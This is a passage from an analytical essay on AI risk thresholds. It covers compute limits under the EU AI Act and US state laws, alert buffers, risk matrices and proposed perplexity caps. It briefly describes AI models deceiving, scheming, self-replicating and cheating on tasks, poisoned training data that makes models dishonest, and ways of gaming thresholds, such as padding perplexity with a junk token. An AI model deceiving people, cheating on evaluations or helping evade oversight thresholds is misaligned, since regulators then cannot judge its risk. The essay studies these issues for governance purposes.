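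The share of top speed that chips reach during training is easy to misjudge. Thomson's developers based their figure on measurements, and their compute total was 2.2 times what they would have calculated by assuming 30% throughout. An error of that size would raise the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

People also disagree about which computation to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training, the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. But the EU AI Act refers to cumulative compute, and one of its recitals includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ of later training is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ if only pre-training counts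 and above it if both count, so a developer close to the threshold may need legal advice. A study for the European Commission's research centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* and co-written by Heim (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, with some exclusions.

### What each line triggers

| Law | Line | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
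|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (an indicator) | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ (a presumption) | Notification, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force |
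| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Published safety protocols for large developers | From 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked |

The 10²³ line comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is hard to check. The Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training exceeds 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data (about 17 trillion tokens, by the formula). A draft set the line at 10²², according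 to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models it had used as examples came from non-commercial research and did not represent the market.

The indicator allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a model trained with fewer than 10²³ is general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

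A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider with duties of its own. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. For Llama 3.1, the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify that model without meeting the indicator, although training a new general-purpose model with the same compute would create a presumption of systemic risk.

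California combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have to publish transparency reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The revenue threshold spares small developers the heavier duties, but revenue has no direct connection with danger, since a start-up's model could be as capable as a large company's.

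New York amended its law before it took effect. The version first passed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law close to California's. They replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.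 Both states' laws could face federal opposition, because President Trump ordered agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

### An old number and the first enforcement

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of parliament, but it was unchanged in *Article 51*, the Commission's online text of the law as of 27 July 2026. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

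Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines as large as those for breaking the high-risk rules (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Crossing the threshold therefore meant answering more questions, a modest consequence compared with a ban or a fine.

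### How well compute tracks danger

Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Even if each of these links is fairly strong, the overall correlation between compute and risk can be weak. As a hypothetical example, suppose the three correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and compute is related to risk only through this chain. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43, so compute accounts for only about 19% of the variation in risk.

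Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the dangers it was meant to catch. Much of her evidence was that small models increasingly outperform larger ones.

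That evidence needs care, because a small model can use more compute than a large one. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which took 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If the small model is better, that counts against judging models by size but not against judging them by compute. Hooker's argument is stronger when the better model also used less compute, which happens as training methods and data improve.

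Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they defend it as a first filter. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as companies that rent out the chips can help check it without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold also tends to exempt small organisations. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

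The most persuasive argument for compute thresholds is that developers plan their compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Under the EU AI Act, they have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but their results come too late to decide how well a company should protect the model's weights during training.

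Heim and Koessler prefer to base the final choice of safeguards on tests of what a model can do, rather than on compute. They would let a company drop precautions that prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

Compute thresholds also suit some dangers better than others. Specialised biology tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would miss nearly all of them. This is presumably why the American order set a separate, lower threshold for biology. But a lower threshold covers many more developers, and Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute predicts the abilities of such tools at all.

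### Three ways the proxy has weakened

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every year, an ability that first took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations takes less than 10²⁵ two years later. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would then cover the first model with that ability but miss later ones trained more efficiently.

Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's output, similarly weakens training compute as a proxy for capability. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities without repeating all of its training, so its own compute understates what it can do. Counting the compute used to produce the larger model's output would help, but regulators would need to know about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the American rules came with an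 independent technical way to verify that developers report all their training.

Heavier computation at the time of use is harder to account for in a training threshold. A model needs about two operations per parameter to write one token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Attempting one problem 10,000 times, with 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take it 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is a lot of computation for one problem, but about 450,000 times less than the model's training took. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one accounts for such use.

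*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training-compute threshold could become as powerful as models above it if given more computation at inference. This effect has limits, since an old model given 100,000 times more computation may not be able to make good use of most of it. Counting inference computation toward the threshold would make a model's category depend on how people use it, which its developer can't know when training it.

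The number of models above the fixed thresholds is growing. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found only one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10²⁵, though outsiders estimated that a few others were too. They found none officially reported above 10²⁶. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵, and newer releases have probably raised that number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. These counts rely partly on estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores, so those estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts scores.

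As training becomes more efficient, there is reason to lower a compute threshold, because models need less compute to reach the same ability. But the growing number of models is a reason to raise it, especially if those near the threshold have turned out to be harmless. Which reason is stronger depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator worried about a fixed ability, such as designing a virus, should lower the threshold as efficiency improves, while one that wants to watch the most advanced models should raise it.

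The EU AI Act mostly aims to identify models at the frontier, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the most advanced models' abilities. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a developer might not know whether its model was among them until its competitors had finished training.

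### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, gives a general account of when fixed lines are worth having. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, as when a legislature bans driving above 55 miles per hour. Much of a standard's content is decided afterwards, as when a legislature bans driving at an excessive speed and a court decides what was excessive. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to do the research and choose the number. Standards take more work to apply, because people have to predict the decision of a court or agency, which then has to decide.

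Kaplow's main conclusion was that rules become more attractive the more often people have to apply them. Let R and S be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. If a law applies n times, the rule is cheaper when

R + nr < S + ns

which means when n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose a compute threshold costs €2 million to set and €10,000 per model to apply, while a standard such as "models that pose serious risks to society" costs €200,000 to write and €100,000 per model to apply. The threshold is cheaper if more than 20 models have to be assessed. For the 165 models forecast to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would cost about €3.7 million and the standard about €16.7 million. The actual number of models to assess is higher than 165, because developers whose models turn out to be exempt also have to find out whether the law covers them.

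Regulators have few staff to judge models case by case. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Without a filter, regulators would have to examine many models just to find the ones that deserve a full evaluation.

Serious mistakes can outweigh what a rule saves. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it produces false positives and underinclusive if it produces false negatives. CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, criticises the Act's single-number thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality, the principle that law should not depend on a particular technical method. Kaplow pointed out that standards produce errors too, because officials can misjudge a case and people can misjudge what officials will do. Rules can also be made more detailed. The American order's separate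 threshold for biology was one way to reduce underinclusion while keeping fixed numbers.

Kaplow's argument is weakest where cases are rare and differ a lot, because a standard lets officials study the few cases that arise. The largest models fit that description better than the hundreds of ordinary ones. It makes sense to use a compute threshold to find the models that need attention and then study each one individually, much as a doctor orders a scan for everyone whose blood test is above some value.

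### Staying just below a line

A fixed line gives people a reason to stay just below it. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) studies income tax in Pakistan, where crossing certain incomes raised the tax rate on all of a person's income, not just the part above the cutoff. If the rate were 5% on incomes up to 500,000 rupees and 7.5% on the whole of any higher income, someone who earned 500,000 would keep 475,000, while someone who earned 510,000 would keep 471,750.

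Kleven and Waseem found sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the cutoffs, which economists call bunching. Yet most taxpayers with incomes just above a cutoff stayed there, even though earning a little less would have left them with more money. Some probably didn't know about the cutoff or couldn't adjust their income precisely.

AI developers plan their compute carefully and have good lawyers, so they should find it easier to adjust to a threshold. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens would use 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations. Cutting the text to 23.5 trillion tokens would bring the total to 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below a 10²⁵ threshold, probably with little loss of ability. Heim and Koessler call compute hard to game because using less of it makes a model weaker, but this deters only large reductions. *Beyond Training* also cites work on how a developer could reach frontier abilities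 while staying below a threshold, for example by reusing parts of existing models.

Nobody appears to have shown that AI developers actually bunch below these lines, and doing so would be difficult. Suppose that 60 models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. On average, between one and two would fall within the 10% just below 10²⁵, and three or more would fall there about 16% of the time. Finding three there would therefore be weak evidence of bunching, even if researchers knew each model's exact compute. Kleven and Waseem had tax records for a very large number of people, while researchers who study AI have a few dozen models and often have to guess the compute.

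### When a line only starts an inspection

A sharp compute threshold is defensible for a gradual risk when crossing it leads only to a report or a closer look. A legislator can require a report above 10²⁶ operations without believing that a model at 1.1 × 10²⁶ differs in kind from one at 0.9 × 10²⁶. It is enough that models above the threshold are more likely to deserve attention and that regulators can't examine every model. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks, which doesn't imply that a platform with 44 million users is harmless.

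This defence fits California's law well and the EU's less well. The EU also requires providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to reduce systemic risks and secure their models, which can be expensive. Heim and Koessler argue that the AI Act can still be read as using compute only as a filter, if the detailed measures depend on what evaluations find. The label "model with systemic risk", like OpenAI's precautionary "High", may reflect a presumption rather than a finding about the model.

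*Article 52* of the EU AI Act provides two ways to correct misclassifications by the compute threshold. Under one, a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider, who knows the model best, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can use test scores to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but can't rely on the model's safeguards. OpenAI similarly rates its models with their safeguards off.

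The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The recital on this power, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer who stays at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or distils a powerful model therefore can't be sure of avoiding the duties. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

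In an invented example, the threshold wrongly catches five models and misses two dangerous ones. For each model, a year of unnecessary duties does 1 unit of harm, and a year without supervision of a dangerous model does 50. Without corrections, the errors do 105 units of harm a year. If three of the five providers win their case after three months, the harm falls by about 2 units. If the Commission designates one of the missed models after six months, it falls by another 25. Designation is the more valuable correction when missing a dangerous model does much more harm than imposing unnecessary duties.

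It is also the harder one to use, because the Commission has to find a dangerous model that nobody was required to report, whereas providers have an obvious reason to contest a burden. In February 2026 the Commission gave lower priority to further rules on the criteria for designation (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). It can still designate models without those rules, and it has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to such models.

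## Buffers, finer scales and numerical risk limits

The EU's compute threshold is easiest to defend when it only prompts a closer look at a model. Some proposed fixes apply the same idea to dangerous abilities by setting a warning point some way below the threshold that matters. Others add more categories, replace categories with numbers, or have every developer use the same line. These proposals differ in how far they address vague wording, overlaps and gaps between categories, and binning.

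### An alert before the threshold

Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Its early-warning tests have an alert point that a model should reach before the critical level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert point for cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought a later version might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

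An alert point has to allow for both measurement error and progress between tests. Take the earlier example of a threshold at 60 and a test with a standard error of 4 points. Suppose that models improve by 3 points a month and that the developer tests every three months. A model at 51 could then reach 60 before the next test. To have a 95% chance of catching it now, the developer needs an alert point of

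c − gT − 1.64s = 60 − 9 − 6.6 = 44.4

where c is the threshold, g the monthly improvement, T the number of months between tests and s the standard error. Monthly tests would raise the alert point to 50.4, so a developer that tests more often can afford a narrower buffer and will have fewer needless alarms.

The buffer is too narrow if a model improves faster than expected, and all-or-nothing scoring makes that more likely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

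| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

An alert based on complete attacks would have given no warning, because the count stayed at zero until the April models. An alert set at an average of 15 steps would have gone off in February. Picking 15 is easy with hindsight, but the average was rising steadily while the number of complete attacks was not, so the average is the better basis for an alert.

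A buffer reduces the chance that a small error leaves a dangerous model just below the line, which is the most harmful kind of error that binning causes. The alert point is also a cut-point, but a mistake there usually leads only to extra testing. A buffer helps little when the line is worded vaguely. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the critical level for cyberattacks requires enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", and nobody can measure how far a model is from that line.

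### Levels tied to trial results

A June 2026 proposal is also meant to fix the wording. It would keep Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would be tied to data that a developer can collect, such as how long people need to finish a task with the model's help and how much a human has to correct the model's work. The levels would track separate bottlenecks in making a weapon, perhaps with one set for knowledge and another for practical work. The developer would commit in advance to which results trigger stronger protections.

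A warning level would reverse the burden of proof, which favours "not crossed" under CB-2. Partial evidence would be enough to trigger a response, and the developer would have to justify not responding.

Suppose Anthropic had promised extra protections for any model that produced work a team would need at least ten working days to reproduce without it. Mythos 5.2, at 15 days, would have triggered the protections, and Claude Opus 5.5, at 8.4 days, would not. Anthropic could have applied this rule without deciding whether either model could replace a world-leading specialist.

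Ten days is an arbitrary number, and the proposal leaves the levels to people with more expertise. The days saved are also only a proxy, since a team that works faster may still fail at a step the trial left out. The proposal is still probably the most useful fix for the weapons thresholds, because it replaces the vaguest part of the definition with something a trial can measure. Several small cut-points also do less damage than one large one, as long as each triggers only a modest increase in safeguards.

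### Green, yellow and red

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts models into three zones for each type of risk. Models in the green zone are fit for routine release with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone, which begins at an early-warning line, need stronger safeguards and a restricted release. The red zone begins at a level of risk the laboratory considers intolerable, where it says developers should suspend development, release or both. In July 2025 it sorted the leading models into these zones.

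| Risk | Placement |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most |

The separate ratings improve on a single label because a model can be yellow for persuasion and green for cyberattacks. But yellow has two meanings here, since the laboratory had measured how strongly models influenced people but lacked the evidence to place most models in green for biology. OpenAI's High label has the same ambiguity.

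A model's colour may also stop being accurate after retraining. In later work, the laboratory found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. A customer who retrains a green model on slightly contaminated data could therefore end up with one that belongs in yellow.

### Why more boxes do not cure the fault

Many organisations rate risks on a grid, called a risk matrix, with probability on one axis and severity on the other. Each box has a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these grids can give the same rating to very different risks, and can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

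In a simple case, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, and the size of a risk is their product. A common colour scheme then rates three risks like this.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.34 | Medium | 0.12 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.99 | Medium | 0.32 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.66 | Low | 0.21 |

A and B are both rated medium, although B is 2.7 times as large as A. C is nearly twice as large as A but is rated lower, because both of its values are just below a cut-point.

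Narrower boxes can still group very different risks together. With ten equal bins on each axis, probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.09 both fall in the lowest bin, although they differ by a factor of 900. Nearly all of the worst AI risks would be in that bin. If each bin instead covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same box can still differ by a factor of almost 100, because the value on each axis can vary by a factor of nearly ten.

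Altman and Royston found that four or five groups preserve most of the information in a single measurement. A risk matrix preserves less because it bins two measurements and then combines the bins. Cox warned that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than chance when more severe harms are less likely. AI risks seem to follow this pattern, with many minor misuses and very few disasters.

Finer scales lose less information than coarser ones, but a small difference can still change the label. They also have more boundaries, so there are more borderline cases to settle.

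### Stating how much risk is too much

A numerical risk limit avoids fixed categories by stating how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A regulator might require that the chance of a model helping someone kill more than 1,000 people stays below 1 in 10,000 a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies use such limits to help set their capability thresholds, but base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses.

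Other industries already use such numbers. American and European aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A fleet of 400 reactors exactly at that benchmark would average one such accident every 25 years.

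Aircraft engineers can't test a new design for a billion flight hours, so they measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in a million uses. This works fairly well because the parts are nearly identical, engineers have years of data on many of them, and nothing deliberately times one pump's failure to coincide with the other's.

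AI developers have none of these advantages. An attacker who gets past one safeguard will look for the weakest of those that remain, so failures are not independent. Developers also replace each model before it has much of a track record. If no disaster has occurred in n years of operation, the highest yearly risk still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. To show from experience alone that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer would need about 30,000 disaster-free years from models alike in every relevant way.

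Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the expected damage from cyberattacks anyway. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global damage from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

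The paper concludes that a developer with a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. That would keep the expected extra damage below $1 billion a year, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. This implies that a public release would cause about $67 billion in extra damage a year. The permitted access would be 7.5% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.75% if it costs $1 trillion, so uncertainty about this one input changes the limit tenfold.

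Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own guesses, offered as illustrations. California's figure also applies to a single incident, not a year's total. The comparison therefore supports only rough conclusions. Even with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, the harm from a public release would be far above $1 billion, while the harm from a release to approved users could be above or below it.

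Unlike a capability level, the calculation accounts for who can use the model. Because it adds all types of attack into one sum, an attack's category matters less. But the vagueness moves from the wording into the estimates. Two evaluators who agree on a limit of $1 billion may still produce estimates for the same model that differ by a factor of ten, and so disagree about whether it exceeds the limit.

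### Scoring the companies' own rules

Company frameworks rarely state a complete limit. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives numbers for the harm but no maximum tolerable probability.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

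Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. As the researchers point out, a stated tolerance is useful even while risk estimates are poor, because outsiders can see when a company relaxes it. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance, a gap that better definitions of the existing categories would not close.

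A single percentage for a whole policy has the same weakness as a percentage for AGI, because a company can make up for a missing risk limit with good audits. SaferAI published its score and reasoning for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, which largely solves this problem for readers who check them. Its researchers acknowledge that the scores involve judgment and measure a company's promises, which may differ from its actions. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic replaced its policy.

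### A shared minimum

Even clear thresholds are hard to compare if each company sets its own. METR found that 9 of 12 published policies included capability thresholds and 8 included conditions for halting development. But Anterola and colleagues found that the thresholds differed in scope, precision and the risks they covered.

| Company | Cyber threshold | What a model has to do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
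| Anthropic | None | |
| Google DeepMind | One critical level | Add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI | High | Automate attacks, or the discovery and use of flaws |
| OpenAI | Critical | Attack many hardened systems unaided, or carry out new kinds of attack |

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's critical level describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI looks at what the model can do, while Google DeepMind looks at how much harm follows. So a model could reach High without reaching the critical level. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies.

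Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all developers, who could still set stricter ones. The thresholds for cyberattacks have several levels. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the entire 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The rule specifies a budget because success rises with computation, so a model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

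The researchers chose "more than zero" because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any other number, such as 5%, would need to be justified. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the interval they use (Clopper–Pearson), a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run can still decide it. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

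The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The rule would be more reliable if the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed 5%. Mythos Preview, with six successes in ten, would pass easily at 26%, and GPT-5.5, with two, would fall short at 2.5%. Someone would have to justify the 5% threshold, but that seems worth doing to get a line that does not depend on one run.

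For biology, the researchers found too little evidence to propose a number. For automated AI research, they would measure the usual pace of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They say this would cover the wording of all three companies' thresholds.

A shared floor reduces vague wording by specifying the test, and removes the overlaps between companies' schemes. It also removes a reason to weaken a threshold, because rivals no longer gain from having looser rules. But it is still a single cut-point, and nobody can currently enforce it. California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a shared standard.

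### Limits based on text prediction

OpenAI has proposed a shared line on a continuous scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

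A perfect predictor would score 0. This is the same kind of loss that Du and colleagues used to find where abilities on exam questions begin. OpenAI measures this loss on internal code kept out of training, before the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigns to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

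| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Further "transformative capabilities" expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key paragraph, in which Pachocki also admits not knowing what the next abilities will be. Although the measurements are precise, nobody can yet say at what values a particular danger begins.

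A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* backed the idea, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description is fair for now, but it would be too harsh if developers settled on a number and a milestone beforehand.

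Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure of capability because it also falls when better methods improve a model without more compute. A METR employee makes this point in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little by this measure, although they came out almost three years apart. In an even clearer example from the Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability.

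Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress (the 95% confidence interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the estimate would transfer neatly, because developers under a cap would put more effort into improvements that the cap doesn't restrict.

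Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan argues that developers who could not improve pretraining would scale up reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Limiting one stage of training could therefore increase the risk.

Average loss per token is also difficult to compare between developers. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, and each shorter piece is easier to predict. Suppose developer A splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and developer B splits it into 320 with an average of 0.65. A predicts the passage slightly better, because its total loss is 200 and B's is 208, even though B's average is much lower. Dividing the total by the number of characters corrects for this, but it does not help when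 each company tests on its own private code, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

A developer could also cheat by making a model reserve 2% of its probability for a meaningless token at every step. The probability of every real token would fall by 2%, and the log-perplexity would rise by about 0.02. A model at 0.75 would then measure 0.77, on the permitted side of a limit at 0.76, and the developer could delete the meaningless token before using the model. Davidmanheim agrees that this kind of sabotage is easy but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives. Inspectors with access to the model would probably catch such a crude trick, which is one reason to want the outside evaluators that Kaplan's post discusses and OpenAI's essays leave out.

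*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. On questions with two options, a model that always assigns 51% probability to the right option gets every question right, with a loss of 0.67. A model that assigns the right option 99% on nine questions in ten and 49% on the tenth gets only 90% right, but its loss is 0.08, so its perplexity is lower.

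Published perplexity scores would let outsiders see gradual change that a label hides, and there would be little room to argue about wording once everyone used the same text. But a limit on perplexity would still be a cutoff on a proxy, and the proxy leaves out later training, which is a large omission.

### Publishing the rate

Some tests measure how often a model misbehaves, so testers can report the results as rates, without a threshold. For example, a tester could publish how often each of five models cheats on the same tasks.

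| Hypothetical model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| A | 1% |
| B | 4% |
| C | 8% |
| D | 50% |
| E | 60% |

A yes-or-no label for "cheats" would put all five models in one group. A cutoff at 10% would separate the top three from the bottom two, but would hide an eightfold difference between A and C. Reporting the rates lets readers apply their own cutoffs.

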